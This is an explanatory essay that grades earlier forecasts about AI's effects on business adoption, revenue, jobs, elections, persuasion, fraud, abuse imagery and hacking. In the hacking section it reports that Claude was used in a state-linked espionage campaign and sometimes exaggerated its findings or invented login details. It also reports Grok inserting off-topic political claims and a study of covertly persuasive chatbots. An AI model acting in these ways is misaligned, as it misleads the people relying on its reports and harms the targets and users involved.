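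About a quarter of firms now use AI by the Census Bureau's measure, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), and the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Some of the increase comes from a change in the survey question. The Bureau used to ask whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services, but in late 2025 it began asking about use in any business function.

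Gartner's prediction about enterprises held for large organisations, the kind it advises, but failed badly for businesses in general. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, which leans towards bigger companies, 88% of respondents said their organisation regularly used AI of some kind in at least one part of its work. The Census counts a plumber with two employees and a national bank as one business each, so its figures mostly reflect small firms, which make up most American businesses. The prediction was also fairly easy to fulfil, because a company "has used" a model if one team has tried it.

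Workers report more AI use than firms do in the Census survey. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it every day. One reason for the gap is that large firms are more likely to use AI and employ a large share of the workforce. Another is that employees can use a chatbot without telling whoever answers the Census survey for their firm.

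Both Gallup figures accurately answer how many workers use AI, but the higher is more than three times the lower. A 2023 prediction that "most workers will be using AI by 2026" would have been correct under the looser definition of use but not the stricter one. Carollo and colleagues found the same unevenness among firms, with adoption growing rapidly but most firms using AI lightly or not at all.

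AI use has also spread much further than its benefits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, no higher than the year before. ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users in two months may have led people to expect companies to benefit sooner. Anyone with a browser can try a free chatbot, but a firm that wants to change how it handles insurance claims has to give the software access to its records, decide who answers for mistakes, retrain staff and often rewrite the process. It may also have to persuade a regulator.

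### What they earn

AI companies usually quote their revenue as a run rate, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. When a company is growing quickly, its run rate is far above its revenue over the past year. Cotra predicted a combined run rate of about $17 billion for the end of 2025, but the outcome was about $30.5 billion. Cotra then realised that the $17 billion prediction was for total revenue over the year, although the question was about the run rate. Total revenue did come to about $17 billion.

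The misreading did not explain the error, since Cotra had multiplied the survey's starting figure by a plausible growth rate. Most respondents seem to have done much the same. The starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion assumed that revenue would grow 3.4 times, but it grew about 4.8 times. Either error alone would have made the forecast a little under 30% too low, and together they made it 47% too low. Epoch AI's analysis puts more weight on the growth error, but the two contributed about equally.

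It's surprising that these respondents underestimated how much money AI would earn, because they were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone. Test scores may be easier to forecast than revenue because researchers publish them often and they have a maximum. The State of AI Report's predictions also scored much lower on investment than on research, which is consistent with this explanation.

The best-known revenue projection from the period is in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. He noted that OpenAI's revenue run rate had reportedly doubled in six months, to $2 billion in February 2024. He wrote that if a big technology company, such as Google, Microsoft or Meta, reached a $10 billion run rate from AI in early 2025 and kept doubling it every six months, it would reach $100 billion in the middle of 2026. He called this a naive extrapolation.

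His date was earlier than his own rule implies. Revenue that doubles every six months from $10 billion in early 2025 reaches $80 billion by the middle of 2026 and $100 billion only in the autumn. Starting from the $2 billion that OpenAI actually had in February 2024, it reaches $100 billion in about December 2026.

People have since shortened the claim to a $100 billion run rate by mid-2026, without saying whose revenue that is. *How did Leo do* (2026), an evaluation its author produced mostly by questioning Anthropic's model Claude, called revenue Aschenbrenner's "clearest miss" because the best figure in March 2026 was $60 billion. A reader replied that being off by less than a factor of two, months before the deadline, did not seem so bad. The author agreed the rating was a bit harsh and changed the wording.

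*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put OpenAI's annual revenue run rate at more than $40 billion by late August and Anthropic's at a reported $65 billion. Their combined run rate had grown from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to about $105 billion, doubling roughly every five and a half months, slightly faster than in Aschenbrenner's rule. More recent figures are mixed. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion annualized, and in December that OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion and had barely moved in two months.

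On these figures neither company had reached $100 billion, so the claim as Aschenbrenner wrote it has failed, unless Google, Microsoft or Meta reached it through AI sales, which are hard to separate from the rest of their business. That could soon change, because Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters, and another quarter like that would bring it to almost exactly $100 billion a year. For the two companies together, the claim was right about the direction but off by a month or two on the date.

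Adding them together is not quite right either, because when a customer buys through a cloud provider, OpenAI records only the share it receives, while Anthropic records the full price, as You and Bye explain. In September many outlets gave OpenAI's run rate as $70 billion. Axios later reported that this figure included partners' sales in full, as Anthropic's does, and that the run rate on OpenAI's usual basis was $20 billion lower. The choice of accounting rule can therefore raise OpenAI's reported revenue by 40%, enough to change the grade of many forecasts.

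A forecaster who relied on business history would have done worse than Aschenbrenner. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* listed the US companies that had gone from $10 billion to $100 billion in yearly revenue within a decade. The fastest, Tesla and Meta, took seven years. Anthropic started 2026 with a revenue run rate of $9 billion and reached $65 billion in seven months. A run rate is not a yearly total, but that difference is far too small to explain how much faster Anthropic grew.

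You and Bye link the acceleration in 2026 to coding agents, programs that write and test software with little supervision, which became good enough around the end of 2025 for many more customers to pay for them. They compare this to the launch of ChatGPT, which multiplied OpenAI's revenue more than tenfold in 2023 before growth slowed to threefold in 2024. Growth could continue for as long as models keep improving if each advance brings in new customers, but it will slow if 2026 was mostly existing customers catching up with one advance. OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn fits the catching-up explanation a little better, though two months is a short time.

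But the AI Digest respondents overestimated public attention to AI. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem in Gallup's regular poll by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. Some expected a much larger rise because they thought AI would visibly take jobs that year.

### Output and jobs

Two papers from March 2023 did the most to set expectations about work. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, Goldman Sachs (2023) estimated that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation, and could raise annual growth in US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, by nearly 1.5 percentage points for ten years after widespread adoption. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) estimated that language models could affect at least 10% of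 tasks for about 80% of US workers, and at least half of tasks for about 19%. The title is a pun on "general-purpose technology", economists' term for an invention like electricity that spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to other inventions.

These numbers were not forecasts of lost jobs, though many readers took them that way. Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a language model, alone or with extra software, could at least halve the time a person needed for it without lowering the quality. They said they were not predicting whether or when firms would adopt the technology. Goldman Sachs expected AI to replace about 7% of US jobs and to assist people in 63%.

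Suppose an office has 100 employees who spend half their time on exposed tasks, and AI halves the time those tasks take. The office could do the same work with 75 people. If it uses AI for only 40% of the exposed work, because the rest is confidential or too risky to hand over, it needs 90. If it then passes the savings on to customers and they order 11% more work, it needs 100 again. Exposure is 50% in all three cases, because it doesn't measure two things that employment depends on: how much of the exposed work the firm hands over to AI and how customers respond to lower prices.

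Estimates of economic growth have the same problem. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2024) started from tasks exposed to AI, which make up about 20% of the economy. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of these within ten years, or 4.6% of the economy. With an average cost saving of about 14% on those tasks, total factor productivity, the part of growth that does not come from extra workers or equipment, would rise by 0.66% over the decade. Karger and colleagues quote this as 0.07 points a year. They also describe work by Aghion and Bunel (2024), who started from the same exposure estimates, by Eloundou and colleagues, and arrived at 0.5 to 1.3 points a year. The high end is more than eighteen times Acemoglu's figure because of different assumptions about adoption, savings and the share of tasks that are profitable to automate.

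Acemoglu based his estimates of savings on early experiments with chatbots, and he argued that later gains would be smaller because the remaining tasks were harder for AI to learn. That was a reasonable guess in 2024. It looks weaker after two years in which models improved most in difficult technical work, such as programming and mathematics, though the slow growth of serious use inside firms supports it.

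None of these growth estimates can be scored yet. Goldman Sachs's estimate applies once adoption is widespread, and a quarter of firms falls short of that. Acemoglu's covers a decade that ends in 2034. An effect of 0.07 points a year is also too small to detect, because US productivity growth often varies by a full point from one year to the next. If AI had added 1.5 points a year since 2023, the effect would be easy to see.

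*One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports one Stanford researcher's view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as the economy entered the "harvest phase" of a J-curve. In this account, firms that adopt a new technology first spend time and money reorganising, which lowers their measured productivity, and the benefits appear later. Carollo and colleagues conclude instead that AI has had only a small effect on aggregate productivity and that the recent improvement mostly reflects causes that came before generative AI. The Census figures support them on timing, since only one firm in twenty used AI in early 2024, which can hardly explain an improvement that was already under way. The figures are weaker evidence for their view of 2025, when use was higher.

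The clearest effect on the economy so far has come from building AI, which neither Goldman Sachs nor Acemoglu tried to estimate. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to simulate what would have happened without the data centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about three quarters of this paid for imports. Imported chips add to investment and are then subtracted as imports, so they don't change GDP. Furman estimates the net effect on GDP at about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the boom in share prices, which makes people feel richer and spend more.

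In the same simulation, unemployment is about 0.3 points lower than it would otherwise have been. If the spending and share prices collapsed, these gains would reverse in the model, with growth about half a point lower in the first year. The estimate is rough, and Furman warns in *What If* that this model tends to show small responses and may understate real ones. The figures also leave out any productivity gains from using AI, which Furman believes are starting to appear but calls "debatable and not large".

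Evidence on jobs comes mainly from young workers. Karger and colleagues describe a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), who found that after generative AI spread, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted generative AI. If AI were the cause, we would expect those firms to have cut the most, so the cause may be something else, such as weaker demand for the firms' services. Gimbel and colleagues (2025) found that the mix of occupations in the US had stayed broadly stable. A 2023 prediction of mass unemployment by 2026 therefore failed, but a prediction that some beginners would find it harder to get their first job might still be right.

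Economists have since made forecasts that will be easier to score. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median respondent in every group expected annual US growth of 2.5%, while official and private medium-term forecasts typically put it at 2.0%. Experts expected that if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the share of adults who work or look for work would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, some 10 million jobs, to AI.

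## Elections, deepfakes and persuasion

More than 65 national elections took place in 2024, and many people expected AI to disrupt them. Their forecasts tended to treat three events as one: someone makes a fake video, voters see it, and some of them then vote differently or stop trusting what they see. But a fake can go unwatched, and voters who watch it can dismiss it. Only a change in votes or trust would disrupt an election, and that is by far the hardest of the three to measure.

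### What people predicted

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk facing the world over the next two years, and said that AI was amplifying them. It based the ranking on a survey of about 1,500 experts. Nobody can score this claim, because it names no event and there is no common scale for comparing misinformation with a risk such as flooding. Measured by deaths, the wars of 2024 and 2025 did far more harm.

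Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* reports that Věra Jourová, the European commissioner who compared deepfakes to an atomic bomb, warned that they could change the course of voter preferences. Her warning cannot be scored because she said only that this could happen. The computer scientist Hany Farid wrote in Farid and McIsaac's *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* (2024) that AI misinformation would "definitely" affect the American vote, though nobody knew by how much. This claim cannot be scored either, because a single changed vote would make it true and nobody could ever find that vote.

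In an October 2023 assessment, the UK Government predicted that by 2025, risks to political systems and societies would become as significant as digital risks such as hacking and fraud. This prediction failed on the public evidence. By the end of 2025, criminals had stolen money with cloned voices, but researchers could not show that AI had changed the result of any election.

In January 2023, a year before the election scare, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues from OpenAI, Stanford and Georgetown published the most careful treatment of the subject, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. Influence operations are organised and usually covert attempts to change what a population believes. The team argued that language models could make propaganda cheaper, bring in new propagandists, and allow new tactics such as one-to-one conversations with a chatbot. They also treated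 spreading a message and changing beliefs as separate stages, a distinction later forecasters often missed. Most of their claims were warnings without dates. Propagandists did start using the tools, but there is still no evidence that this changed many minds.

When Meta released its LLaMA model in 2023, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that it would not bring a wave of misinformation, because the hard part was getting people to see false stories, and AI did not make that easier. Their forecast held for 2024, although avoiding a "misinformation apocalypse" is a low bar. Earlier warnings also supported their view. OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 partly because of the same fear, and people issued similar warnings before the 2020 American election. In 1912, when the worry was retouched photographs, a US bill that would have made it a crime to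 edit a person's picture without consent failed in the Senate.

### The fakes of 2024

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan then checked their view against all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections. They judged each case by its apparent intent. A video of a candidate saying things they never said counted as deceptive, but a parody, an openly AI-translated speech or an unintentional chatbot error did not.

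Half of the 78 cases were deceptive. Four of those 39 were financial scams that used a politician's likeness. Of the remaining 74 political cases, 35, or 47%, were meant to mislead voters. Campaigns and their supporters accounted for 22 of the 78 cases, and in 19 of the 22 they seemed only to want better campaign material. One Californian candidate with laryngitis typed messages for a clone of his voice to read aloud. In Venezuela, journalists used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals.

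For each deceptive case, the two researchers estimated the cost of making something similar with a photo editor, a video editor or a voice actor, and it was never more than a few hundred dollars. Other counts also suggest that AI was a minor tool. The News Literacy Project, which tracked false claims about the American election, found "cheap fakes", made by ordinary editing or staging, seven times as often as AI-made ones. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes were more than 20 times as common as AI-made ones.

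The cost comparison is convincing for a single video, but less so for a campaign that needs 10,000 different messages, which would cost $3 million without AI at $300 each. Kapoor and Narayanan were also scoring their own forecast, using their own estimates.

The best-known cases are weak evidence about how deepfakes affect votes. In January 2024 up to 20,000 people in New Hampshire received a phone call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. Within days the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in such calls (Tuquero 2024, *'Not the AI election'*), and it later fined the person responsible $6 million. The call was a recording, so a human impressionist could have made it. To stay at home because of it, a voter had to believe that the president was calling personally to ask them not to vote.

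In Slovakia, fake audio clips portrayed the leader of a liberal party discussing vote rigging and a rise in the price of beer. *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections* (Frazier, 2025) groups this with the 2024 cases, but Slovakia voted in September 2023. The party lost, and people have since cited the clips as proof that a deepfake can swing an election. In Moldova, one fake video showed the pro-Western president banning a popular tea, and another showed her endorsing a party friendly to Russia. Frazier thinks that forces tied to Russia probably made the first, which drew a lot of attention. The president won re-election. Without evidence about how individual voters reacted, neither result shows whether deepfakes can swing an election.

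### The 90% claim

One forecast was only about the volume of AI content. *Facing reality?* (2022), by the European Union's police agency, Europol, said experts estimated that "as much as 90%" of online content "may be" synthetic by 2026. The only source it cites for this is Nina Schick's book *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*, published in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Europol defined synthetic content very broadly, as anything AI had generated or manipulated, and said people made most of it for games or to improve services.

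The caution soon disappeared. Harrison, in *Experts*, quoted Europol's wording correctly, but under a headline that 90% of online content "will be" AI-generated by 2026. The British assessment of October 2023 used the same year for its vaguer statement about a "large proportion" of content, and may well have drawn on the same claim. *Dream machine* (2026), a work on the creative industries, gave the forecast as 90 to 99% by 2030, citing Gartner and Europol.

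Researchers usually measure AI text by running detection programs, which make mistakes, over a large sample of pages. *Machine-Made Media* (2023) covers 3,074 news sites, on which 1.07% of the 1.2 million articles from January 2022 appeared to be machine-written. At first the average share was higher on mainstream sites (0.88%) than on misinformation sites (0.39%), partly because news agencies automated routine reports on financial markets. Misinformation sites then sharply increased their use of machine-written text. In 2025 the marketing firm Graphite estimated that humans and AI each wrote about half of new web content.

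Figures for video vary much more. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) gives the share of AI-made videos under various TikTok hashtags in three countries. For #trump it was 34% in Poland and 17% in Germany, and for the Polish hashtag meaning "pope" it was 42%. The samples look small, since the exact Polish figure for #trump, 34.48%, matches 10 videos out of 29. The figures also don't measure what share of viewing went to AI-made videos.

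Europol's original sentence cannot be scored, because any figure up to 90% is consistent with "as much as". The headline version has almost certainly failed, since half of new web content in 2025 is far short of 90% of everything online, which includes decades of older material. Counting every photograph sharpened by a phone's software could make the claim true, but it would then be irrelevant to deception.

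### Why 2024 was quiet

The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found no significant evidence that AI altered results in the British, French, European or American elections. This may be because AI content has little effect on votes, because companies kept the worst of it from appearing, or because researchers missed its effect.

Frazier argues for company safeguards. Anthropic banned the use of its models for campaigning and election interference, monitored conversations with an internal tool called Clio, sent users to authoritative sources for voting information and published what it learned. OpenAI did much the same. Both reported that people trying to manipulate the American election with their models had little or no success.

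The timing of Anthropic's safeguards weakens the case that safeguards kept the 2024 elections quiet. Anthropic tightened its rules nearly halfway through the year and first used Clio in the American elections, after many other countries had voted. If safeguards had made the difference, the earlier elections should have gone worse. But Kapoor and Narayanan found that AI misinformation had much less impact than people feared in every country that had voted. In India, people used deepfakes more for trolling than for spreading false information, and in Indonesia, the campaign of Prabowo Subianto, a former general, used cartoon avatars to soften his image. Chatbot safeguards also don't stop people from making fakes with ordinary editing software. The safeguards may have reduced the number of fakes, but the evidence that they protected the results is weak.

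Poor detection is harder to dismiss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one experiment in which people took AI-written text for human writing 77% of the time, and another in which they took AI voices for real speakers 80% of the time. The WIRED database had 78 cases and a similar list by the German Marshall Fund had 133, but both probably missed a great deal, especially text. Motyl and Gurley's *Don't Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks* cites a survey in which 47% of American voters said they sometimes saw what they thought was AI-made election content, but voters can't report AI content they don't recognise.

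Poor detection could explain the low counts of fakes in 2024 more easily than it could explain the normal election results. If a hidden campaign had moved a vote by ten points, voters, pollsters and losing candidates would have looked for a cause, but a one-point shift would fall within ordinary polling error. The normal results are therefore evidence against large effects, but they can't rule out small ones.

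Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the small effects to demand. People look for stories that fit what they already believe, so a false story mostly reaches those who agree with it, and they will accept a crude fake as readily as a polished one. More false stories then compete for the same readers. They say this explanation applies best to polarised countries where the main parties can already reach voters equally well, so it may be less true elsewhere.

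### Can AI change people's minds?

AI proved very persuasive in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic.

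The AI models moved opinions by about 13 points more than the neutral chat did. This effect was 8.2 points larger than that of ordinary people, 5.6 larger than that of the best performers in a persuasion tournament, 5.9 larger than that of professional canvassers and 4.6 larger than that of elite debaters, who included four world champions. Eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly help the debaters.

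The AI's advantage came from volume. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, and accurate claims were no more persuasive than inaccurate ones. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised giving by 21 pence per person and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

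When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers had paid participants to have the conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot that 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota used for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some of the voters used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others kept using the normal chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation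 about the policy at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers differ), while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. If a basic income of $1,500 a month had been a ballot measure, the covert argument would have shifted about 1 vote in 100, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have shifted about 21.

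The covert chatbot reached too few people and had little effect on those it did reach. It mentioned basic income in 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to encourage it. The covert instructions raised the share of people who met an argument from the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those people, a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. Low reach therefore accounts for a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, and the weakness of a passing mention for a factor of about five. People with more openings for the topic met more than twice as many arguments but did not change their minds any more.

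Users whose chatbot covertly tried to persuade them were also more likely to say it seemed biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company could make its chatbot push users harder, but more people would notice. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball, and the public noticed quickly.

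The experiment does not show what a determined company could do, because Velez and colleagues changed only the model's instructions and did not train it to persuade, and participants knew they were in a study. But the topic probably made persuasion easier, since few Americans have firm views on basic income. The comparison also favored the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that much of that effect would have faded by an election several months later.

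### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns used AI openly and on a large scale two years later than people had expected. Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that spending was more than 3,000 times higher than for the 2024 elections, which implies that campaigns spent less than about $62,000 for the 2024 elections. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party produced 90% of the ads.

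Reported spending on AI-made political ads rose during the year. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) reports 33 ads and about $20 million in spending by May, and 164 ads and just under $80 million by early September. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a total of $137 million in October and reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. The Wesleyan researchers find ads through news reports, disclaimers and their own viewing, so they miss some. They also include ads that AI only "enhanced", so not all the money went on fully synthetic videos.

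These sums are for showing ads to voters, which Kapoor and Narayanan had identified as the expensive part. AI made the ads cheaper to produce, and campaigns paid to distribute them as they would any other ad. Some ads were plainly fictional. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes one, viewed millions of times, in which the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico appears in a dress and sings about transgender children. Others were closer to the deepfakes people had feared. *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that Mike Collins, a Republican Senate candidate in Georgia, released a fake video of his opponent, Senator Jon Ossoff.

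The forecasts therefore need two grades. The prediction that AI-made attack ads would be a normal part of the 2024 campaign was right about the direction but two years early. The prediction that AI would disrupt the 2024 elections failed, and calling it early would be too generous, because nobody has yet shown that the 2026 ads changed a result either. Velez and colleagues note that earlier researchers found only small effects from ordinary campaign ads, and there is no obvious reason to expect AI-made ads to do much better. They may even do worse, since FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* points to growing evidence that such ads can backfire on the candidates they are meant to help. A small effect could still decide a very close race, but that would be almost impossible to prove.

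## Hacking, fraud and abuse images

Most of the gradable predictions about AI and crime come from two British documents that give dates and use the probability yardstick. The UK Government published one in October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the branch of the intelligence agency GCHQ that helps British organisations defend their computers, published the other, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, in January 2024.

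A scam email written with a chatbot is a misuse of AI even if nobody falls for it. But the two documents are mostly about damage and uplift (the help that attackers get from AI). Police forces and charities publish figures on damage, though there is little public evidence on uplift, which limits what can be graded.

| Prediction | Stated probability | Deadline | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital risks will be the likeliest to appear and do the most harm (2023) | none | end of 2025 | Held |
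| Criminals will adopt generative AI as fast as the public does (2023) | 80–90% | end of 2025 | Cannot be scored |
| Criminals' use of AI will make abuse images more frequent and sophisticated (2023) | 80–90% | end of 2025 | Held |
| AI will fully automate hacking (2023) | 25–35% | end of 2025 | Held, since it did not happen |
| Criminals will have less success in creating novel malware (2023) | "less likely" | end of 2025 | Held |
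| AI will increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks (2024) | 95–100% | January 2026 | Cannot be scored |
| Attackers will achieve more advanced uses of AI (2024) | 25–35% | end of 2024 | Held, since they did not |
| AI will help attackers most with deceiving people and least with moving through networks (2024) | mostly none | January 2026 | Cannot be scored as a whole, but one part failed |

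### Fraud

British officials expected AI's "digital risks" to be more likely and more harmful by 2025 than its risks to politics or physical systems. They counted cyber attacks, fraud, scams, impersonation and child sexual abuse images as digital risks. The prediction was right, because criminals did use AI to steal money and make illegal images, while its effect on elections stayed too small to detect. It was also fairly safe, because online crime was already a large business in 2023.

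Their claim that criminals were "highly likely" to adopt generative AI at the same pace as the general population cannot be scored, because nobody surveys criminals about their use of it. Even for ordinary workers, the adoption figure depends on what counts as use.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, victims reported $10.3 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. This doubling is weak evidence of an effect from AI, because losses had almost tripled in the three years before ChatGPT became popular, from an FBI total of $3.5 billion in 2019. Yearly growth slowed from about 43% between 2019 and 2022 to about 27% between 2022 and 2025. Extending the earlier trend would have led to a prediction of about $30 billion for 2025.

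AI may still have had an effect, since growth might have slowed even more without it. The total also depends on how many victims complain to the FBI and how much of their money people keep and move online. AI-assisted fraud does happen. In early 2024, for example, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with AI-made imitations of colleagues. But a handful of cases is not enough to estimate what share of the losses involved AI.

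The institute asked its panel in May and June 2026 to forecast the FBI figure under two scenarios. If AI progress is slow until 2030, the median expert expects losses of $25 billion in 2026 and $46 billion in 2031. If progress is rapid, the figures are $31 billion and $70 billion, and experts give a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in 2031. Even the rapid forecast implies growth of only about 22% a year from 2025 to 2031, which is slower than the growth since 2022. The experts therefore expect growth to slow in both scenarios, but by less if AI progress is rapid.

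### Abuse images

Officials also thought it "highly likely" that criminals' use of generative AI would make child sexual abuse images more frequent and more sophisticated. This prediction is easier to grade, because any AI-made image is direct evidence that somebody used AI.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images and works to get them removed, published its first large count in the same month as the government's assessment. It found that users of one dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-made images in a month, and its analysts judged nearly 3,000 of them illegal. The officials were therefore predicting that an existing problem would grow.

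The forecast came true. The charity confirmed 51 reports containing AI-made abuse images in 2023 and 245 in 2024. It found 13 AI-made videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. The move from still images to video also fits the prediction that the material would become more sophisticated. The forecast's Brier score is about 0.02, close to a perfect score of 0.

These counts depend on where analysts look and how hard, and one report can cover a page with a single image or with thousands. But extra searching could not plausibly explain a 260-fold increase in videos in one year. In 2024, AI-made material still appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of the more than 290,000 reports the charity confirmed. AI-made images can also have victims, because offenders have made images of real children, including children whom others had already abused.

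### Hacking up to the end of 2025

The prediction that AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025" could mean that AI would not carry out any attack without human help, or that it would not be able to replace skilled hackers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests models on hacking tasks of graded difficulty. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of the apprentice-level tasks, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AI could therefore already do some very simple hacking on its own, so the officials presumably meant that it would not replace skilled hackers.

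On that reading they were right. By late 2025 the best models completed half of the apprentice-level tasks, and one had managed some tasks that normally require ten years of experience. Models could work alone on tasks that take a human expert a little over an hour, up from less than ten minutes in early 2023. That was fast progress, but a serious intrusion takes much longer than an hour.

The nearest real case became public in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. The attackers got into only a few of the targets, and Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented login details.

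Anthropic could see only what the group did with Anthropic's own model, and outsiders cannot check the 80 to 90% figure. The share of work a model does is also a poor measure of its independence, since a person who makes six decisions can still be running the operation. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, so the campaign was not fully automated, and the forecast scores 0.09.

Officials also wrote that criminals would be "less likely" to succeed in using generative AI to create novel malware (new kinds of malicious software). "Less likely" is not on the yardstick, and because it follows a list of crimes that they called "highly likely" to accelerate, it could mean any probability below 80%. If it meant that criminals would have little success, the prediction was correct on the public evidence. In May 2025 the NCSC thought that attackers were almost certainly using AI to write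 basic malware, but it expected AI to improve existing methods rather than create new ones.

The NCSC's January 2024 forecasts are harder to grade. The agency judged it almost certain that AI would make cyber attacks more numerous and more damaging within two years. Grading that forecast means checking both whether attacks got worse and whether AI was a cause.

The NCSC's count of "nationally significant" incidents in Britain supports the first claim at first, rising from 89 in the year to August 2024 to 204 in the following year. But it fell to 80 in the year to August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reports in *NCSC annual review*. AI models improved greatly during that last year, so the count is clearly a poor guide to what attackers do with AI.

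The assessment also included a test of the second claim: increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks "will indicate" that attackers had managed to harness AI. The test is weak because attacks can increase for many other reasons. By the same reasoning, the fall from 204 to 80 would indicate that attackers had stopped using AI. The NCSC (2024) concluded in its annual review at the end of 2024 that criminals were already using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks. They probably were, but the agency was in effect judging its own forecast, and the public evidence does not show how many attacks AI added.

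"More advanced uses" of AI in hacking were "unlikely to be realised before 2025", according to the January 2024 assessment. This prediction held through 2024, but Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in September 2025.

The NCSC also forecast how much AI would help three kinds of attacker at each stage of an attack:

| Stage | Most capable states | Other capable states, firms selling to states, organised crime | Novices |
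|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deceiving people, getting passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malicious software | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Moving through the victim's network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

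The ratings, from lowest to highest, are "minimal", "moderate", plain "uplift" and "significant". They have no numerical values. To score the whole table, researchers would have to give some attackers AI and others only ordinary tools, then compare how well they did at each stage.

The fourth row looks wrong on a rough check against the espionage campaign. Anthropic said Claude did much of the work of moving through victims' networks, with little human direction, and the group was apparently in the "most capable" category. One campaign by one group is thin evidence, but "minimal" is a strong word and the campaign fell within the forecast's two years.

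The NCSC's error may come from treating training data as the bottleneck. It wrote that training AI on good data would remain crucial to 2025, so only attackers with large resources, such as states with their own stores of malware, would benefit from AI in sophisticated attacks. It added that this might matter less as better models spread. The group that Anthropic caught used a general-purpose commercial product, which had become good at hacking largely because it had become good at programming.

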